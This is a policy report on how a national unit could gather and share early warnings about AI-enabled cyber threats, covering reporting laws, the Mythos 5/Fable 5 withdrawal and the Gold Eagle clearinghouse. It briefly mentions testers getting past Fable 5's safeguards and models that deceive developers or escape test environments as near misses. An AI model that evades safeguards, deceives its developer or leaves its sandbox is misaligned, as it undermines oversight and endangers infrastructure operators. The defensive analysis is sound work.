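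The order required agencies to design the framework within 60 days. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the final text to invited companies, including Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. The government does not appear to have published a list of participants either.

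Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, models must stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part, and they have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, because customers will use much the same version, but it leaves less time to deal with any problems found.

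The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. It also can't influence developers who don't care about the US government's goodwill. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two Chinese open models. A warning unit has to test such models itself as soon as they are released.

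Keeping the review framework secret may reduce participation further. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing won't volunteer, because they know too little about the process. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials left most open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition from left and right wants the text published. The government has some reason to hide the cyber test, but much less reason to hide the instructions for submitting a model, because companies need them to take part.

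### Test results and reports of misuse

A unit that cannot test a model can still ask for the developer's results. Companies publish many of these in system cards, but usually on the day of release, which is too late to give defenders a head start. In the European Union, developers that have signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. A warning unit should ask for important results as they appear during training. It also needs to know how much computing power the tests used and whether the developer has changed the model since, because AISI has found that both can affect the results.

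Developers can report misuse only after customers have the model. During an attack, the unit needs these reports immediately, along with the kind of technical traces that Anthropic left out of its 2025 espionage report. The developer may not keep these records for long. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. If a victim takes five weeks to discover an intrusion, the developer may no longer have the conversations that explain it. The unit should arrange in advance how to ask a developer to preserve particular records while investigators seek legal permission to read them.

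### Incidents and near misses

Laws on what developers must disclose are most specific about incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report incidents, and the code of practice adds deadlines for developers that have signed it.

| Rule | What developers must report | Who reports | Who receives it | Deadline | What stays confidential |
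|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law |
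| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, a category close to California's | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
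| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that have signed the code | As under the Act | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This leaves out much of what a warning unit wants to know. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody gets hurt, the developer may not have to report it. Axios notes that the state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. The five-day rule in the European code probably fits such a case better, but it binds only signatories, and Meta refused to sign.

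The deadlines are also too long for early warning. Some ARTEX intrusions succeeded within hours, so a report that arrives after 15 days or even 72 hours can help only later victims. The unit still needs a phone line that developers are willing to use on the first day.

California may send the incident reports it receives to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. A national unit should therefore sign agreements with the state offices and ask for same-day copies of reports. Congress has not passed a law that defines an AI incident or assigns responsibility for investigating one, and Axios found that the White House framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

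Near misses mostly fall outside these rules. The main exception is California's clause on deception, which can apply before a model has hurt anyone. A wider duty would be hard to write because officials would have to specify how close to harm an event must come. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A unit can start with examples instead of a definition, such as an agent that got out of its test environment or a safeguard that failed for a day before anyone noticed.

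The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to monitor their own models more closely. CNA reports that they agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Those controls should reveal near misses, but a warning unit will learn of these only if someone reports them to it.

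### Exchange among developers

Developers face many of the same attackers, so one company's discovery can protect the others. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a private channel for sharing such discoveries. All six have joined a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. If one company finds a way to bypass a safeguard, for example, the others can check whether it works on their own models.

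Governments should not assume that they receive the information shared through this channel. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, said that contact with government is separate and that many developers handle it through their own voluntary arrangements with bodies such as CAISI. He urged policymakers to build on these channels because new institutions take longer to earn trust. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public.

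Meserole's preference for existing channels is reasonable, but a government that relies on them will receive only what each company chooses to pass on. The Forum also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers. A unit could ask the Forum to forward any report that affects two or more members, without naming the company that sent it. The unit would then learn about shared weaknesses, and each company would have less reason to fear embarrassment. The unit should offer something in return, such as early notice of an attacker's methods, or members will have little reason to agree.

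### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only source when a company decides not to report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They may go to California's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025, and European whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

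California's rule does not cover an engineer who notices a danger but whose job does not involve safety. More general employment laws may protect that person, but few people will study them before deciding whether to speak up. A unit should publish a short explanation of who is protected and offer a contact who can answer questions without taking a name.

Whistleblowers may see only part of the evidence, and some have a grievance against their employer. The unit can check an allegation by asking the developer for test results it could plausibly have requested anyway, which also helps hide the source.

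### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government received worrying information about Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and had no settled procedure for handling it. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it look for weaknesses in those safeguards before the launch.

On 9 June, AISI's Xander Davies wrote that his team had found a way past the safeguards within hours. It worked on single questions and, after two more days, sometimes on multi-step attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported this, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that a separate finding from Amazon, not AISI's, had alarmed the Commerce Department.

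On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

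Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without any trick. It described the method as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Ma (2026), a cybersecurity executive who had seen the research also said it wasn't geared toward attack. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

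Anthropic claimed that no tester had found a universal way past the safeguards. AISI had announced only that it was making substantial progress towards one, so both statements could be true, but AISI's tests had produced some malicious multi-step actions. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the weakness narrow, and the government published too little for outsiders to judge whether it was.

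The government has given few reasons of its own. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restriction on Fable because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

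Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching foreign military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks public evidence about the models' offensive abilities gave some support to that finding of risk.

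The weakest part of the government's case is the claim that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

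Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on enough of its answers. It finds this reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It also finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign national. Members of Congress questioned this new use of export controls in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). On 23 June, a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

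On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

More access before release would probably not have prevented this dispute, since the government had already helped to test the safeguards. The two sides had not agreed on what result would justify a withdrawal. A procedure agreed in advance could have set that standard, for instance that a bypass justifies withdrawal if it gives attackers a serious ability they couldn't get from models already on sale. It could also have required a written technical finding and had CAISI repeat the demonstration within a day or two.

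A procedure could also have allowed narrower remedies. The blanket withdrawal left the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure without it for two weeks. Officials could have exempted them from the start or restricted only Fable's cyber functions.

Officials sometimes need to act before they have proof, because a dangerous bypass can spread online within hours. A statute could let them suspend a model immediately for perhaps 72 hours, then require written reasons and a review by someone who did not make the first decision. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. If the June finding was as minor as the company claims, such a rule could have ended the suspension by 15 June.

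### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Voluntary reporting is faster and more candid than mandatory reporting. An engineer can call a trusted contact about a strange result before anyone knows whether it matters. When the law requires a report, the company's lawyers get involved and may remove any guesses from it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 gives lawyers another reason to be cautious.

Compulsory reporting covers more developers than voluntary reporting and makes their reports easier to compare. A voluntary scheme misses the companies that don't join, and those that do join can count different things. If one reports ten near misses and another reports none, the unit can't tell which is safer. When every developer must report the same events, a low number is better evidence of safety, although a company can still fail to look for them.

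Five large American developers gave CAISI access without any law requiring it, which is a fair argument for the voluntary approach. But the White House framework has some of the disadvantages of both voluntary and mandatory systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the framework amounted to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, complained that only technology companies could know what was in it, according to Fortune (2026). A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework.

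Officials need the capacity to use the information that a law makes developers share. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would make CAISI tests compulsory but would not let the centre block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could go ahead. An understaffed CAISI would then receive every important model but finish testing few of them.

The best arrangement is probably to require developers to report a few facts and let them share the rest voluntarily. Within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident or near miss, a developer would have to report what happened, which model and version were involved, whether the danger is continuing and who might be affected. These facts fit on one page, need little legal analysis and can be compared across companies. The developer's engineers could then discuss causes and uncertain findings with the unit, under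 a promise that regulators won't use those conversations to punish the company.

A negligent company could abuse that promise by confessing everything to the unit. The law should therefore protect only what the company tells the unit, so that a regulator could still penalise it for the same conduct using evidence found independently. The law should also punish deliberate concealment more heavily than late or incomplete reporting, so that a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report.

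## Working with critical infrastructure operators

Many cyber warnings end with a request to a bank, hospital or water company to change a system. These operators often can't stop their equipment without interrupting a service, and the unit may have no power to make them act. The unit therefore has to request changes that operators can make, and send its warnings through people they already know.

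### What an operator needs to know

A warning should name the product and versions at risk, because an operator first has to find out whether it has them. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026) reports that on 25 November CISA added ten entries to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using. Five were in Mitel's MiCollab communications platform, version 10.3 and earlier, and three were in a Danfoss controller that supervises refrigeration.

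A manager can check a version number in minutes if someone has kept a list of what the organisation runs. The search takes longer when the flaw is in a component built into other products. Many applications and hosting services contain PHP, so during October's emergency patching federal agencies had to ask contractors and service providers where it was running, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP*. Suppliers can shorten the search by providing a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

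The operator also needs to know how urgent the problem is, and a severity score is a poor guide to that. Three of the Mitel flaws scored between 5.3 and 5.9 out of 10, yet attackers were using them. CISA set deadlines instead, giving federal agencies three days to fix eight of the ten flaws and two weeks for the others. These deadlines don't bind private operators, so the unit should also explain the reasons for them. If attackers can only use a flaw over the internet, a company whose controller has no internet connection may be able to wait for its next maintenance day.

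A warning should list immediate steps in the order operators need to take them. When attackers exploited flaws in Ivanti's remote-access devices, CISA told agencies to install the update and to investigate whether anyone had already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 advised customers to preserve memory and logs before restarting a device. Rapid7 also warned them not to rely on a clean result from Ivanti's own checking tool, which the attackers had evaded. An engineer told only to install the update might have destroyed the evidence and then trusted the tool's result.

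Some operators can't install a patch, and sometimes there may not be one. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. A warning should therefore include a temporary protection. For a flaw in Cisco's Expressway products, the security company F6 told customers who couldn't update to restrict two network ports to trusted machines (Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*). If no technical measure is possible, the unit can suggest a manual one. For example, staff at a food warehouse could disconnect a vulnerable refrigeration controller and check temperatures by hand.

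### Why one warning does not suit every operator

A large bank has security staff on duty at night and software that can search thousands of machines for traces of an intruder. It wants technical details as early as possible, even if some later turn out to be wrong. A small water utility may rely on a contractor who visits once a week. If the unit sends both of them the same list of suspicious network addresses, probably nobody at the utility will have the tools to use it.

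A hospital may have a capable IT team but less freedom to act. Staff can't restart a system in the middle of an operation, and they may need the manufacturer's help to change a medical device. They need to know which clinical services a fix would interrupt and for how long. Rushing a fix is also risky, because a faulty update can take a service down.

The table shows how a unit might warn all three about the same invented flaw in a device that lets staff connect from home.

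| Operator | What the unit sends | What to do today | If there is no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Technical details that its software can read, within an hour | Find every affected device and search for intruders | Isolate the devices and move staff to another connection |
| Hospital | A technical notice for IT staff and a plain one for clinical managers | Find out which services use the device and agree a time to restart it | Block outside access while keeping clinical systems running on the internal network |
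| Small water utility | One page, followed by a phone call to the manager and the contractor | Ask the contractor whether the plant has the device | Disconnect it and operate the plant on site until the contractor can visit |

Phoning small operators takes a lot of time, but they may gain the most from good warnings. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, makes this point about local governments in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Local governments may lack the resources to find and deal with new flaws on their own. A unit can't phone thousands of utilities in one day, so it should arrange in advance for state officials or an industry group to make the calls.

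Operators of every size are slow to patch flaws. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and took a median of 43 days to do so, up from 32. GitLab sells tools for this work, but Verizon's figures still suggest that most organisations patch much too slowly to meet a three-day deadline. Wording a warning more urgently will not help an operator that has no staff free to patch.

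### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to tell operators about the most important flaws first. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the June executive order and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). It coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

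Companies and researchers now use AI models to scan code for flaws, and several may be searching the same program while nobody examines another. Gold Eagle is supposed to start coordinating before anyone reports a flaw, by spreading these searches across different programs. It concentrates on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, because infrastructure depends on it and volunteers often maintain it.

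When a scan finds a flaw, the finder reports it through a central system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates with the government. Anyone can use VINCE to report a flaw to Gold Eagle, according to the launch report in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

In August, CISA and the Treasury added software, also called Gold Eagle, to handle AI-generated reports in bulk. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Validation means checking that a flaw is real, since AI models can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Removing duplicates saves software makers from reading the same report many times. If a report then meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, the system opens a case in VINCE.

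The case goes to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the Software Engineering Institute that can bring in the software's maker. Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that a White House official said engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them. Gold Eagle is then supposed to help distribute the patch to agencies and operators.

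An operator that is already under attack needs a different reporting route from one that has only found a flaw. The law firm Wiley stresses, in an alert republished by Mondaq, that reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle is separate from reporting an incident. A unit should print both contacts on every warning, because an engineer who finds both a flaw and an intruder may not know that they are reported separately.

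### An invented backlog

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 10,000 reports a week and 60% of them are duplicates. That leaves 4,000 separate reports. If a quarter of those are valid, the clearinghouse has 1,000 real flaws. If software makers can fix 200 a week, the backlog grows by 800 a week, or 41,600 in a year.

These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. Ten thousand reports a week is 520,000 a year, and Jay Gazlay, who leads CISA's vulnerability management, said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*). CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, gained more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by 18 September, or about 1,800 a week (SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026).

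Automation helps most at the start, when reports are sorted. If an analyst needs half an hour for each of the 4,000 separate reports, the clearinghouse needs 50 analysts working 40 hours a week. If AI correctly rejects 90% of the 3,000 invalid reports, about 16 analysts can read the rest. HackenProof, a platform that rewards researchers for finding flaws, said in October that AI already sorted 70% of its submissions without human help (Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). But software makers can still fix only 200 flaws a week, so the backlog grows just as fast as it would without AI.

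Prioritising makes the backlog less dangerous without making it smaller. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 new flaws are dangerous because attackers can reach and exploit them. If makers fix flaws in the order they arrive, they will repair about 10 of the dangerous ones and leave 40. If the clearinghouse identifies all 50, makers can repair every one and still fix 150 others. Gazlay follows this logic when he says that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and tells agencies to concentrate on systems connected to the internet and on flaws that attackers have already used.

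That is good advice for a team with too much to do, but prioritising has limits. If the clearinghouse recognises only 40 of the 50 dangerous flaws each week, as many as 520 missed flaws could accumulate in a year. If 300 of the 1,000 are dangerous, even a perfect ranking leaves 100 dangerous flaws a week unfixed.

A ranking can also become outdated. Gazlay's team used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw that could only disrupt a service into one that let an attacker run code remotely. In the Ivanti attacks, intruders combined three flaws, one of which was useful only to someone who already had access to the device. A clearinghouse should therefore rank its old cases again whenever a much stronger model appears, and check whether several minor flaws in one product would be serious if combined.

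Even with a perfect ranking, operators still have to install the patches. If they fully dealt with only 26% of the 200 patches, as in Verizon's figures, about 52 of the week's 1,000 flaws would be fully fixed. Extra money for scanning would not raise that number.

### The experts' doubts and the official replies

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. In an August Cybersecurity Dive article, he argued that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should restore CISA's staff and its relationships with operators. Several industry schemes do overlap with Gold Eagle, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, the security company Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat.

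Stamos is probably right about much of the scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, notes that the government can coordinate only those who take part, and researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the worry about false reports is already somewhat outdated because companies have become better at checking what their models find.

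The case for a government role is stronger when it comes to telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it, which Lorenc himself considers an important job for government. The government knows which industries hostile states are targeting, and a private scheme has less reason to help a utility that isn't a customer. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them.

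Critics also object to the Treasury's leadership because researchers have worked with the CERT Coordination Center for decades but have no such history with a finance ministry. This seems less serious in practice, because CISA helps run Gold Eagle and researchers who use VINCE still deal with the same team.

The staff shortage is harder to address. Moussouris thinks the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for enough analysts, in which case reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute replies that automation and AI will analyse and rank reports before they reach the team. That would reduce the reading, but people would still have to persuade reluctant software makers to write patches. No official appears to have explained who will pay for more of that work.

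A central store of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to attackers. Moussouris asks why they would break into a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The administration did not specify at the launch how it would protect the data. One sensible precaution is to store working exploits outside the main database and delete them once the software's maker has confirmed the flaw.

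Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may also hesitate to tell the government about a flaw with no fix when they don't know what legal protection they will get. Gold Eagle could then miss the cases in which operators most need a temporary defence.

Moussouris asked the Treasury in August to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, passed on or fixed. Officials have described its capacity and aims, but these don't show whether it works.

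### Channels to the operators

Sector ISACs are often the quickest way to reach operators because they already have the contact details and know the equipment. Two days after Gold Eagle's launch, WaterISAC, the water industry's ISAC, sent utilities a summary, *(TLP:CLEAR) White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The label "TLP:CLEAR" means anyone may pass the text on. An ISAC can also tell members which pumps or billing systems contain the affected software, which a national unit might need days to find out.

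An ISAC's weakness is that operators have to join it, and the smallest may not have the money or time. The unit should therefore ask each ISAC for a list of organisations it doesn't reach and find another route to them, such as a state regulator or an equipment supplier. Large companies have other options, such as the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose members include nearly 50 leading companies. It announced in November that chief executives from six more sectors had joined (Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*). The alliance exchanges information with ISACs, so it could help when a flaw affects banks and power companies at once.

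In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC, so that infrastructure sectors could exchange information about threats to and from AI. It does not appear to have opened by December 2026. If it does open, it should probably pass its information to the existing ISACs and leave them to contact operators, because a small hospital that already ignores some of its alerts will not benefit from another source of them.

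Besides warnings, operators and officials need a forum for discussing weaknesses before a crisis. In the United States, that forum was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Trump administration abolished it in 2025, to protests from operators and experts.

Its replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council in which companies and officials can exchange information and advise the department through CISA. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years at first, and the Homeland Security Secretary can extend it.

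ANCHOR-CI may make companies more cautious than CIPAC did. CIPAC reportedly gave participants protection from liability, but ANCHOR-CI's founding notice does not mention any. The 2015 information-sharing law may still protect some companies, though industry groups were seeking its long-term renewal as of November (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). But a power company's lawyer who has to work out before every meeting whether the law applies may tell the engineers to listen and say nothing. CISA could prevent much of this by publishing a page that explains which conversations the law covers.

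### Early access for defenders

Some defenders can use a new model before the public does, so they don't have to wait for a warning. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations used Mythos to search for flaws in their own software and in widely used code. OpenAI has a similar coalition called Daybreak. The value of such programmes depends on how long it takes attackers to get comparable models. In July, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months for open-weight models.

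Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. They have the staff to run a model on millions of lines of code and check its results. A small water utility lacks such staff and probably can't change the software in its pumps. It benefits only if its supplier takes part, writes a patch and helps install it. Makers of old or custom-built industrial equipment may do none of this, and some have gone out of business.

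Volunteers who maintain open-source software can also be left out, because they receive reports from everyone with early access but may not have the model themselves, or the time to use it. Luta Security argues that AI now produces reports much faster than people can check them and fix the flaws. AI developers could ease this burden by requiring anyone who uses early access on other people's code to send a tested patch with each report of a serious flaw.

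Early access can turn up thousands of flaws, but this does not protect operators unless they install the fixes. A unit that helps choose participants should therefore ask when each serious flaw was found, when the maker released a patch, and when most affected operators had installed it.

It should also reserve places for the suppliers of small operators. A company that makes control systems for 2,000 rural water plants may protect more people by joining than another large bank would, even if it needs outside engineers to help use the model.

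### Britain's two cyber programmes

Britain is spending £70m on a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre and £60m on a National Cyber Shield. The centre is the closer equivalent of Gold Eagle, which mostly receives software flaws that other people have found and then has to work out who uses the software. But a centre that looks for weaknesses across infrastructure can start with an operator's exposed system, so it already knows which operator to contact.

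The two pilots are still the best evidence for the British approach. Encouragingly, their total of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities includes repairs, which Gold Eagle has not reported. But the pilots covered government systems, where officials can instruct the people responsible. A private water company has to find the money for repairs and may have to wait for its supplier. The total also isn't broken down by how dangerous the flaws were, and the invented example has 1,000 real flaws in a single week.

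The two programmes will therefore need to pay for repairs as well as searches. If an engineer costs £100,000 a year, a tenth of the programmes' combined £130m would pay for 43 engineers for three years. These engineers could visit hospitals and small utilities that have received a warning and can't act on it, starting with those whose exposed systems the centre has already found.

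## Deciding who may see what

Each person who receives a warning may be able to act on it, but may also pass it to someone who will misuse it. A unit therefore has to decide who needs each fact and consider what would happen if it spread. Secrecy is also dangerous, because people can't defend themselves against a threat they don't know about.

### Intelligence sources and useful detail

An intelligence agency may know about a planned attack because it has an informant or is reading the attackers' messages. If a warning mentions something that only a few people knew, the attackers may work out how the agency learned it. They could kill the informant, and the agency might miss the next attack. But if the agency removes too much detail from the warning, an electricity company that receives it learns only that it should be careful.

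Governments protect sensitive information about threats by classifying it. In the United States, an official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its release could do. To read it, a person must have a security clearance at that level and need the information for their work. Clearing a few people at each large operator lets them discuss a threat with the agency, but they can't explain it to the uncleared engineers who have to change the equipment.

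The agency should therefore also write a sanitised version, which tells readers what to do but leaves out how the agency knows. Some agencies put this version below a "tear line" in the secret report, so that officials can release it quickly in an emergency. Technical facts are often the easiest to release. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a sign of an attack, such as a malicious website, can be unclassified even if an agency found it through a secret operation. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. These figures don't show how many of them helped anyone.

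When the unit sends out an unclassified warning, it chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label that limits who may pass the warning on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who the recipient may share it with |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the same organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and the organisation's clients who need it |
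| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same professional community, but not in public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own. They work mostly because a recipient who ignores them may stop receiving warnings. They can also stop a warning from reaching the right person. TLP:AMBER covers an organisation's clients but doesn't mention its contractors, and a small water utility may depend on a contractor for every technical change. The unit can solve this by stating in the warning that recipients may share it with their contractors.

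### One finding in five versions

This example is invented. Government testers discover that an unreleased AI model can use an unreported flaw to take control of PumpGate, a controller for water plants. An intelligence agency has already told the unit that a hostile group bought two PumpGate controllers. The unit could write to its five audiences as follows.

| Reader | Marking | Text |
|---|---|---|
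| Intelligence agency | Secret | "On 3 March an unreleased model took control of PumpGate 4.2 in 40 minutes, using a flaw its maker does not know about. You reported on 20 February that the group had bought two of these controllers. Does it know about the flaw? Please reply by noon tomorrow." |
| AI developer | TLP:RED | "In our test on 3 March, your unreleased model exploited an unknown flaw in PumpGate 4.2. Please keep all records of the test and restrict access to this version of the model. Please also check whether users of your released models have tried to attack PumpGate. This is urgent." |
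| Software maker | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | "PumpGate 4.0 to 4.2 will accept some commands without a password. The attached file shows how to reproduce the problem. Please confirm it within two days and tell us when you can release a fix. This is urgent." |
| Operators | TLP:AMBER | "PumpGate 4.0 to 4.2 has a serious flaw, and there is no fix yet. Disconnect remote access today and operate the pumps on site. Call us if you find a login you do not recognise. You may show this notice to your maintenance contractor." |
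| Public, once a fix exists | TLP:CLEAR | "PumpGate 4.3 fixes a flaw that could let an attacker control water pumps. Operators should install it now." |

The developer and the software maker don't learn about the hostile group, but the word "urgent" is enough for them to start work that day. The maker also doesn't learn that an AI model found the flaw. This protects the developer's unreleased product, but a maker who knew might expect other people with strong models to find the flaw soon. If the maker proposes to wait three months, the unit should ask the developer for permission to tell the maker that a model found it.

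The operators' version leaves out how the attack works but names the product. Anyone with a capable model could then start searching PumpGate for flaws, so the unit should assume that secrecy will weaken from the day it sends this notice.

None of the five texts contradicts another. Leaving a fact out is much safer than denying it. If the public version claimed that nobody hostile had shown any interest in PumpGate, the unit would be lying, and a later leak would make operators doubt its other warnings.

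### Information hazards and preparedness

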